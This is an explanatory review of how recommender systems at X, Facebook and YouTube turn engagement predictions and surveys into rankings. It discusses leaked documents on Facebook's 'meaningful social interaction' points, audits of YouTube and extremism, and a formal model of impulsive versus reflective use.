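# How recommender systems are tuned to user preferences and local context, and the risk that they manipulate users

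## How a recommender ranks items and what it counts as a preference

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user. It picks the videos on a YouTube home page, the posts in a Facebook feed, the next song on a streaming service and the restaurants a map app lists first. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. This matters for items such as news, because people cannot search for an event they have not heard of. Modern recommenders grew out of the collaborative filtering programs of the 1990s, which recommended items that people with similar taste had liked.

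Platforms tune recommender systems to signals that they take for users' preferences. Most of these signals are engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. The tuning is useful because nobody could sort through a day's uploads by hand. But there is a persistent worry that software rewarded for holding attention will exploit people's weaknesses, or reshape their tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. How far the worry is right depends on which behaviour a platform records, how much weight it gives each kind, and what it does with the result.

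### From a pool of posts to a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024), which has co-authors at Meta, Google and Spotify, describes the basic design that most large recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, fairly crude search selects a few hundred to a few thousand candidates from what may be billions of items. A slower model then scores each candidate, usually from predictions of how the user will react to it. Many systems then re-rank the selected items by comparing them with one another, so that five videos on the same subject do not appear in a row.

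The recommender at X, formerly Twitter, is unusually easy to study because the company published much of its ranking code in 2023 and again in 2026. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed the 2023 version. For each request, the system gathered roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple model filtered these posts, and a larger neural network then estimated the probability that the user would like, repost, reply to or otherwise engage with each remaining one.

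The 2026 version makes its predictions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, from January 2026, the model works from the last 128 posts that the user engaged with. In the code's documentation, X (2026) lists fifteen behaviours that the model predicts, including negative ones such as blocking or muting the author and reporting the post. X also claims to have removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, but people still choose the weights that combine the predictions.

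Further rules apply once the predictions have been turned into a score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the August 2026 code, traced them with the help of an AI system, so the details deserve some caution. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The ranking selects fifty posts and the user is shown thirty-five; the extras replace any that a final visibility check removes.

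The platform then logs what the user does with the feed and uses the logs to train the next version of the model. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which behaviour produces data, the data shapes the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see influences their behaviour. The logs therefore record how people reacted to the posts an earlier model showed them, but not how they would have reacted to the posts it left out. X's code reserves a place, around the fifteenth slot, for a little-seen post from a small account, which provides some of the missing data.

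### One score from many predictions

The central calculation is short. Let *p*ₖ be the predicted probability of behaviour *k*, and let *w*ₖ be its ranking weight, the number that sets how much that behaviour counts. The score of an item is the weighted sum

S = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Take two posts and two behaviours:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with weights 1 and 5 | Score with weights 1 and 15 |
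|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A ranks first when a comment counts for five likes, and B ranks first when it counts for fifteen. The order flips at 7.5. The user's tastes and the predictions are the same in both columns, and only the value the platform assigns to a comment changes. Li and Gao likewise treat estimating the probabilities as forecasting and setting the weights as a judgement that the platform makes.

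X has publicly revised that judgement. In 2023 a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5, so a reply counted for 27 likes. The August 2026 weights cut the reply to 5.0, or ten likes. Post B would win under both sets of weights (treating a comment as a reply), but its scores against the other post would change from 0.43 against 0.235 to 0.175 against 0.15. In the August weights, copying a post's link counted for 40 likes, a ratio given in the title of a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a commentator who reads each release, the weight on "not interested" then went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in four steps.

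*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, not counts of what other people have done. In August a report had a weight of −234, and people on X divided that by the 0.5 weight for a like and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare behaviours need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. If the model gives a viewer a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 points, about what a 47% chance of a like would add.

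Reweighting may also have less effect than the two-post example suggests. When Li and Gao put X's 2026 weights into their simulation of the 2023 system, the resulting order of posts correlated at 0.995 with the old one, where 1 would mean no change. They think the problem is adding the reactions together, because a surplus of one then makes up for a shortage of another. A post that draws many quick likes and reposts can therefore climb even if nobody had much to say about it.

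Li and Gao tested the idea on tweets from the 2024 American election, comparing tweets with equal total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on tweets linking to low-credibility sources, compared with 46.4% on tweets linking to high-credibility ones. They propose ranking a post lower unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. In simulation, this cut the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8% at the stricter settings. It did not reduce exposure to individual claims that a language model had rated misleading, and Li and Gao conclude that predictions of engagement carry little information about whether a claim is true.

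All of this concerns the part of the system that outsiders can inspect. Kumari reported in August 2026 that X still withholds the models that predict whether a post breaks its rules (*X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

### Three kinds of preference

Suppose Maria spends forty minutes most nights watching clips of strangers arguing in car parks. Her revealed preference, which is what an observer would infer from her behaviour, is for these clips. In a survey, she says she would rather have watched the cooking videos she subscribed to, which is her stated preference. She also has meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, including how other people or systems may change them. For example, she would be pleased if the app got her to enjoy jazz, which she has wanted to like for years, but annoyed to learn that it had been building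 up her appetite for arguments.

Neither Maria's survey answer nor her behaviour is a fully reliable guide to what she prefers. Stray and colleagues mention that survey answers shift with the wording of the question, that people say what will make them look good, and that many respondents pay little attention. Behaviour can mislead because people choose from habit, don't know the alternatives, or have stopped expecting anything better. The way a system measures satisfaction can also introduce error. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as satisfaction will score them as more satisfied with everything they read.

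Lerman argues that the errors are biased towards impulses. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict, so a system that gets better at predicting behaviour gets better mostly at predicting impulses. Her paper proposes this as a framework and does not measure the effect. Kleinberg and colleagues have built a formal model of a user with conflicting preferences. The kind of behaviour must matter too, since a reply takes more thought than a like, although some replies are impulsive insults.

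Viewing time takes the least effort from the user, who only has to stop scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted with approval that the 2023 code did not seem to predict whether a user would linger over a tweet. Its reason was that people linger over things they would never choose to share. X's 2026 code does predict this. In August the weight was only 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds of predicted viewing added as much as a like predicted with certainty.

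Platforms still rely on behaviour, mostly for practical reasons. It provides orders of magnitude more data than any survey, and the data arrives within seconds, in time to affect the next screen. Behaviour also bears on revenue, because a service that sells advertising needs people to be there to see the advertisements. Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive the design of feeds and that the safest design is sometimes not the most profitable. But the link between behaviour and revenue is looser than critics tend to assume. Stray and colleagues point out that subscription services depend on renewals, which current recommenders handle badly, and that many platforms choose advertisements using a separate system with a different objective.

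A platform can survey a small sample of users, train a model to predict their answers from behaviour, and apply its predictions to all users. Stray and colleagues describe this as common in industry, and warn that the predictions need regular checks against new survey answers. Meta-preferences get much less attention. A survey could ask about them, but the questions that Stray and colleagues cite, such as Facebook's on whether a post was "worth your time", are about single items rather than how a person's tastes are changing.

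### Proxies, and what optimisation does to them

Clicks, survey answers and predicted survey answers are all proxies, which are measurable quantities that a platform optimises in place of what it wants. Stray and colleagues' definition of engagement reflects this by covering behaviour that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. A correlation makes a proxy useful, but it doesn't make the proxy safe to optimise hard, partly for statistical reasons.

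Suppose that an item's proxy score equals its worth to the user plus an error, and that worth and error are independent, each following a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread. Then on average half of any item's score is error. An item that scores 1 is worth about 0.5. An item that scores 4, which a recommender might find in a pool of thousands, is worth about 2, so its score overstates its worth by 2 rather than 0.5. Under these assumptions, selecting more strictly for high scores still helps the user. It can stop helping when whatever causes the error also lowers the item's worth. For example, if anger raises the number of comments on a post and lowers its worth, the top of a ranking by comments may be worse than the middle.

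People also adapt to what a recommender rewards. When teachers prepare pupils for an important exam by teaching to the test, the scores become a worse measure of what the pupils know, an effect often called Goodhart's law. Similarly, when replies raise a post's reach, some people write posts just to provoke replies. Mick reports that X has begun labelling posts that push readers to reply and intends to give them no credit for those replies, though he could not confirm from the public code that this last step was switched on.

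Platforms check changes with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a system. Stray and colleagues describe a process in which a team tries a change on old data, then on a small group of users, and releases it more widely if the target measure improves and the others stay within limits. When the measures disagree, people inside the company negotiate. Randomisation makes an A/B test strong evidence that a change caused a difference, but only in what the team chose to measure. A test that counts clicks will favour the version with more clicks, whether or not anyone is better off.

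Some newer systems learn the combination that engineers used to set by hand. Engineers train a reward model on behaviour or human judgements to score another model's outputs. They then train that other model with reinforcement learning, in which it tries outputs and those that earn more reward become more likely. This is one form of preference tuning, which means training a model so that its outputs score higher on some measure of user preference. The reward model's score is also a proxy for user preference, and reinforcement learning is a powerful way of optimising it directly.

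Stray and colleagues found in 2024 that most deployed recommenders were "myopic", ranking items by the user's predicted reaction to the next screen. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning can plan a sequence of recommendations, accounting for how early ones affect later ones. In one educational setting, such a system led students to learn faster and finish more courses than a fixed sequence did. As of 2024, however, reinforcement learning had mainly been used to raise engagement over longer periods.

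What counts as a good prediction also depends on local context. This can mean the circumstances of a request, such as the time, the video now playing or the phone's location, or it can mean the language and society of the person making the request. As an example of the second kind, X's August code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that withholds certain posts from recommendation, with the relevant statute quoted in a comment beside it. Mistakes about immediate circumstances, such as recommending a restaurant that has closed for the night, are usually noticed quickly, but people who live elsewhere can miss mistakes about a society. Stray and colleagues expected bias in their list of values because nearly all the participants in the workshop behind it lived in the United States, so they drew on African philosophical traditions, among others, to offset it.

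### Misreading, regret and changed wants

Critics of recommender systems often run together three complaints that call for different evidence.

Recommenders sometimes infer the wrong preferences. A woman might read six articles on kidney disease because her father is ill, then find her feed full of the subject for a month. Better signals of what users want or a working "not interested" button would help, and platforms have a strong commercial incentive to provide them.

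Maria's case is different because the system correctly predicts that she will watch the arguments, and more data would only make that prediction more accurate. The complaint is that the feed serves a want she regrets. Evidence for this has to come from what she thinks on reflection, or from what she does when she can limit her own future use. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment by Allcott and colleagues in which people who had abstained from social media for a time, or who could set limits on their future screen time, used it less afterwards. This suggests habit and weak self-control. It does not show that personalised ranking in particular is to blame, since researchers have found similar habits in viewers of broadcast television, which shows everyone the same thing.

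The most serious charge against recommender systems is that they change what people want. This is hard to establish from logs alone. If Maria watches more clips of arguments in June than she did in January, her taste may have changed, the system may have discovered a taste she already had, or more such clips may have been available. Audits with automated accounts generally find that clicking on a topic brings more of it, but they can't measure changes in taste because bots have none. Stray and colleagues report that several simulations with different assumptions produced polarising shifts in preference, while the evidence from real users was mixed. They also note that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender, so a two-week A/B test could miss most of the effect.

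People sometimes want their preferences changed, as when they take a music appreciation course, so a changed preference is not a harm in itself. Critics usually object to manipulation, which is influence that works covertly or by exploiting weaknesses, against what the person would endorse, though scholars dispute the exact definition. By this definition, a feed that exploited Maria's weakness for arguments could manipulate her even if her tastes stayed the same. If it openly helped her come to like jazz, as she had hoped, that would not be manipulation.

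## Facebook and YouTube change what their rankings optimise

Facebook and YouTube changed the main signal in their rankings after deciding that the old one was a poor measure of what people valued. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that started conversations. YouTube switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by viewing time in 2012, and later added viewers' ratings of what they had watched. Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. Nobody has leaked comparable documents from YouTube, so outsiders rely much more on the company's own account.

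### Points for meaningful interaction

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and they had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that the company never established why, though its teams came to partly blame professional video.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research linking passive viewing to lower well-being, and expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result of the change. The ranking already used reactions, comments and shares. Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would now also prioritise posts likely to start conversations.

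Staff called the new goal meaningful social interactions, or MSI, and measured it in points. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's article for CNN, describes how staff set the point values in little more than a month. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts the extra feedback would lead people to write. A comment therefore scored well partly because it encouraged its recipient to post again, whether or not it was worth reading.

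| Interaction | Points, first half of 2018 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | |
| "Love" and "sad" reactions | 5 | 4 later in 2018, 1.5 and then 2 in 2020 |
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 4 later in 2018, 1.5 and then 0 in 2020 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | |
| RSVP to an event | 15 | |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | |

The 2018 points come from Metz. Hagey and Horwitz give the same values for likes, reactions, reshares and comments, but they list 30 points for an RSVP and 5 for a reply to an invitation. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post article on the same leak by Merrill and Oremus (2021), is the source for the later changes to reactions. Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it had at least about five different words. It then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for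 members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger still earned nine points, the same as nine likes before any such reduction.

Facebook counted the points after interactions had happened, and designed its ranking to produce as many points as possible. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review based on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes several uses for such a number: a goal for the whole company, a team's target for the next six to twelve months, a test of whether to launch a change, or a term in the ranking formula. Facebook used MSI in more than one of these ways, so a mistake in the points could affect which changes it launched as well as which posts it showed.

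The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it slowed the fall in comments and, for the most part, raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 research note in which time spent looking at the News Feed rose. These two findings may be based on different measures.

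The gains were uneven, though. By April 2018 optimising for MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September Facebook had chosen eleven countries to receive a mixture of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

### Anger in the feed

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest on the platform. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued about race. Facebook's ranking gave a long comment the same points whether or not it was friendly.

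In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of thirteen other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, since a provocative headline could produce both.

Two researchers reported in April 2019 on what political parties had told Facebook. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt unable to stop. The parties had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own conduct, but they were also admitting to something unflattering, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish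 political pages over fifteen months. This is much weaker evidence because the period began with the Catalan independence crisis of autumn 2017, before MSI existed.

The "angry" reaction provides a better test because Facebook eventually stopped counting it. In 2019 the company's data scientists found it much more often on political misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving the reactions different values that year, but managers dropped the idea at the last minute. In September 2020 Facebook cut the value of "angry" to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus do not give the size of these improvements, but the findings suggest that Facebook had little to lose by making the change sooner. In choosing the new value, the team also consulted communications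 staff on whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public, according to Metz.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post had made a routine decision sound sinister, since Facebook had given "love" and the other new reactions the same weight. The objection is partly right. In 2020 people clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so at equal weights "love" contributed about 26 times as many points. The "angry" clicks did harm because they were concentrated on particular posts. Facebook also misread some of them, since Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to click "angry" to signal dislike, but the ranking then showed them more posts like the ones they disliked.

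Facebook had a separate system for demoting harmful posts, which could cut a post's score in half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion, and halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed. Live video, which Facebook wanted people to use, could have a weight of 600. Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

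### What Facebook rolled back

Company researchers focused on downstream MSI, a term in the formula that raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A user might therefore see a post largely because of how strangers would react to it later. When tests showed that reducing this term also reduced the spread of false content, Facebook removed it for political and health posts in spring 2020.

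Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other posts. In her account of the meeting, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook announcement, describes a plan for one such test. It would run for a month and include 4% of users in most of the countries that Facebook considered at highest risk of violence. A quarter of these users would be a control group, and the rest would each get one of three changes: a slowdown on posts moving quickly through reshares, a demotion for posts at least two reshares from the original, or the removal of downstream MSI from all posts. Staff wanted to cover all posts because the software that identified political content missed much of it in these countries. Facebook was already demoting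 distant reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, according to the announcement.

Facebook disputed the newspapers' account. Clegg (2021), the company's vice president of global affairs, denied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that it ignored its own research. He told Platformer, in *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, that the ranking used thousands of signals and a growing number of surveys. A spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames MSI for polarisation in general, but it does not address the Polish party's complaint.

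In written answers to the Senate, Facebook (2021) said that it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. That is hard to reconcile with Stepanov's memo, which shows at least one case in which a loss of engagement was enough to block a fix.

In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. News also became less visible on the platform, a decline that *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes to Facebook's ranking changes. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would bring political content back and rank it by engagement signals such as likes and views.

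### YouTube learns from a few survey answers

YouTube's early home page showed everyone the same popular videos. Its later, personalised system relied on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on several videos and finds only people talking about the match in their bedrooms. In 2012 YouTube added viewing time, which it calls watch time, to the system. Views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube says more people kept coming back in the long run.

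Watch time doesn't measure whether viewers valued a video, a weakness that Maria's forty minutes of car-park arguments illustrate. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five.

YouTube has survey ratings for very few viewings, so it trains a model to predict the rest. Each training example pairs a survey answer with information about the viewer, the video and how the viewer behaved. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come closer to the answers people gave. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training and uses them to check the model. The ranking then combines the model's estimate of how a viewer would rate a video with predictions of behaviour such as clicks, watch time and likes. Cunningham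 and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues that describes such a system at YouTube.

Suppose the model predicts that Maria would watch a video of an argument for ten minutes and a cooking video for five. It also predicts a 20% chance that she would give the argument four or five stars, and an 80% chance for the cooking video. The argument ranks first by expected watch time. If the ranking multiplies minutes by the chance of a high rating, the cooking video ranks first, with a score of 4 (5 × 0.8) against 2 (10 × 0.2). YouTube does not publish its actual formula, and says that the importance of each signal varies from viewer to viewer.

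How much this helps depends on how accurate the predictions are. One platform told the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' review that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real survey answers, where 1 would be perfect. If a video's predicted rating is then two standard deviations above the average, its real rating will on average be only 0.4 standard deviations above. Predictions this weak can still slightly improve billions of recommendations, but any single prediction is unreliable.

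The survey also has problems. People rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, which may be why YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Testing the model on held-back answers doesn't show how people who ignore surveys would have responded. If the feed gave someone a taste for conspiracy videos, they would probably rate those videos highly, so ratings can't reveal a harmful change in taste. YouTube partly acknowledges this problem, saying it would not recommend flat-earth videos even to viewers who reported being very satisfied with them.

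Satisfaction has remained YouTube's official aim. Its help page for creators gives its goals as helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. In a 2025 interview covered by Search Engine Journal, Todd Beaupré of YouTube said the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do.

### Planning ahead, and the question of extremism

YouTube has also used reinforcement learning to choose candidate videos from a pool of millions. The reward depended on signals such as viewing time. Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described the system in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019).

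YouTube's logs were difficult to learn from because they recorded reactions to videos picked by older versions of the recommender. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each logged example by how likely the new system was to pick that video, divided by how likely the old one had been. If the new system was twice as likely to pick it, the example counted double. In live tests, a version of this correction adapted to showing several videos at once raised viewing time by a little under 1%.

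The paper attracted attention because a system rewarded for later viewing might learn to change the viewer. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in 2019 that Chen had told a conference the system could lead users towards a different state instead of recommending familiar content. YouTube replied that the system was meant to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias towards popular videos. Chen's remark could describe either broadening users' interests or manipulating users, and a rise in viewing time would be consistent with both.

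Several researchers have tested whether YouTube leads people to extreme political videos. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Ribeiro and colleagues traced commenters across more than 300,000 videos and found that many moved from milder channels to more extreme ones over the years. But comments do not show what brought people to a video, and the recommendations the researchers collected were not personalised.

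Haroon and colleagues audited YouTube in 2023 using 100,000 automated accounts, each assigned a political leaning. YouTube recommended videos that matched that leaning, and as the accounts kept watching, a growing share of recommendations came from channels the researchers classed as problematic. That share never exceeded 2.5%, although over a third of the accounts came across at least one video from such a channel. The researchers found no meaningful rise in how ideologically extreme the videos were.

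Studies of real viewers give less support to the idea that recommendations are the cause. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) examined the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019 and found that people's viewing of far-right videos largely reflected what they looked for elsewhere online. Annie Chen, Nyhan and colleagues later found that most people who watched extremist channels in 2020 subscribed to them or arrived through outside links.

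Hosseinmardi's group then gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users. Some accounts then watched what the real user had gone on to watch, while others followed only the recommendations. The accounts that followed the recommendations ended up with a less partisan mix of videos, particularly when the real user was a heavy partisan viewer.

The evidence is therefore against the strong claim that YouTube steered ordinary viewers to extremism, at least in recent years. YouTube says published papers show that it does not do this, but it leaves out the less favourable findings. It also reports that after it began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, viewing of them through recommendations to non-subscribers fell by 70% in the United States. If that is right, the recommender had previously supplied more than three times as much of this viewing, so audits after the change provide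 little evidence about the years before it.

### One classifier at a time

Demoting borderline videos is an example of "values engineering", a term used in *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), an earlier paper by Stray and other co-authors. A company decides that some quality matters, has people label examples of it, and trains a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) to apply their judgement to everything else. The company then uses the classifier's output to raise or lower items in the ranking. YouTube first did this with racy and violent videos in 2011, then demoted sensational tabloid content in 2015 and addressed videos of minors in risky situations in 2016. For borderline videos, its evaluators follow public guidelines to judge whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive or potentially harmful.

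The method resembles the satisfaction model, except that the labels record what evaluators think of a video rather than whether a particular viewer liked it. This lets a platform act on values that viewer satisfaction doesn't measure. But companies have dealt with one problem at a time and have seldom involved users in deciding what counts as a problem. The approach also depends on the classifier working everywhere, and Facebook's political classifier did not. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists leaked papers that include an internal complaint that demotions fell disproportionately on posts about Palestine.

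Demoting low-quality items often reduces engagement at first but may increase it later. Three weeks after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5%, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite test by removing many quality measures from some users' rankings. After a month these users viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a week or two, which in both cases would have favoured the version that did worse in the long run.

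Cunningham and colleagues conclude from such cases that quality measures often help retention, meaning that people keep coming back. They are less sure about surveys on single items. They knew of no clear public evidence that these help retention, though several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with it. Surveys do seem to affect what people see. In a fifteen-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how likely users were to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

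The review also gives reasons to doubt that a feed without engagement predictions is a safe default. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed. On Facebook, time spent fell by 20% and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. On Instagram, time spent fell by 10% and the share of untrustworthy posts rose by 20%. The ordinary rankings used quality measures as well as engagement, so the result does not show that ranking by engagement alone favours reliable sources.

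### Small effects or weak measurement

Facebook's surveys on the 2018 change gave mixed results. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. But when Facebook compared people who had the new ranking with people who did not, the number reporting the highest satisfaction was 0.5% higher under MSI, or one extra person for every 200 who would have given the top answer anyway. This comparison is better evidence of the ranking's effect, since people may have disliked their feeds in 2018 for other reasons, but the benefit was tiny. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people about their general well-being and found no difference between people with the change and a group that had gone six months without it.

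Results like this are normal. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually move well-being, polarisation and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. The experiments Meta ran with academics around the 2020 American election are consistent with this. One paper listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* found that reshares increased the amount of political news people saw but had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions.

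Small samples could explain some of these null results. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, an experiment needs roughly 6,300 people in each group, and for an effect of 0.01 it needs about 157,000. But sample size probably doesn't explain the result of Facebook's well-being survey. If Facebook split the 100,000 people evenly, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.03 if only a tenth of them were in the comparison group. MSI very probably did not change the average user's answers by more than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with the ranking it replaced.

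An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a change lowered well-being by half a standard deviation for 2% of users and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, and Facebook's survey would probably not have detected it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are harmless to most viewers but may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Narrower questions can detect effects that questions about life in general do not. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% while general well-being stayed the same.

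The experiment's design also has a flaw that a larger sample would not fix. It compares two groups of readers who follow many of the same parties and publishers, so it largely misses any harm that reached both groups. If Polish parties wrote nastier posts because of MSI, for example, people with the old ranking saw nastier posts too. Switching individual readers from one ranking to another does seem to affect them little, but we can infer little from that about how the ranking affects what everyone writes.

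To measure that effect, Facebook would have had to change the ranking for whole countries, chosen at random, and compare what people there then posted. By September 2018 it was using a different mixture of signals in eleven countries, but it had not chosen them at random. It developed the policy in response to falling use in India, so comparing these countries with others could not have separated the effects of the ranking from existing differences between the countries.

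## Twitter and X: what users engage with and what they say they want

YouTube and Facebook survey their users because people can spend longer on a feed while getting less out of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of when this happens. Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, is a good place to look for it in practice. Its users could choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and a chronological one, so researchers could compare the two without the company's help.

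### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues start with a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If it had held salad, the guest would have welcomed the refill. A platform that assumes users want whatever they view can make the same mistake, even if its only aim is to make them happy, as the researchers generously assume in their model.

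The model splits a user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. Each item it wants is worth *v* on average, but viewing it means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability *p*, that item appeals to it so strongly that the user moves on to the next one even if the reflective self would rather stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

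A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self gets through 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W*. This gives

Items per visit: T = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value of a visit: S = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If S would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero.

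Suppose that a clip Maria wants is worth 1.5 to her and the time it takes is worth 1.

| Clips on offer | *q* | *p* | Clips per visit | Net value to Maria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows would look identical in an A/B test that measured session length, since Maria watches six clips instead of five in both, even though she is better off in one and worse off in the other. If engineers kept making the clips more moreish, her sessions would lengthen to 7.5 clips, where visiting is worth nothing to her, and she would then quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users abruptly delete their accounts.

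Moreish content can still be good for people if whatever makes it gripping also makes it better. If a clip's value rises with its moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + *ap*, then more moreishness helps Maria as long as *a*/(1 − *q*) is greater than *W*/(1 − *p*)². The left side is the extra value she gets from the clips she wanted, and the right side is the value she loses by being stuck for longer. With *a* and *q* both at 0.8, a visit is worth 2.5 to her when *p* is zero and 3.5 when *p* is 0.5. Beyond that its value falls, but her sessions keep getting longer until *p* reaches about 0.86. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare until *p* reaches 0.5, and a bad one from there to about 0.86. If *a* were below 0.2, it would be a bad guide throughout.

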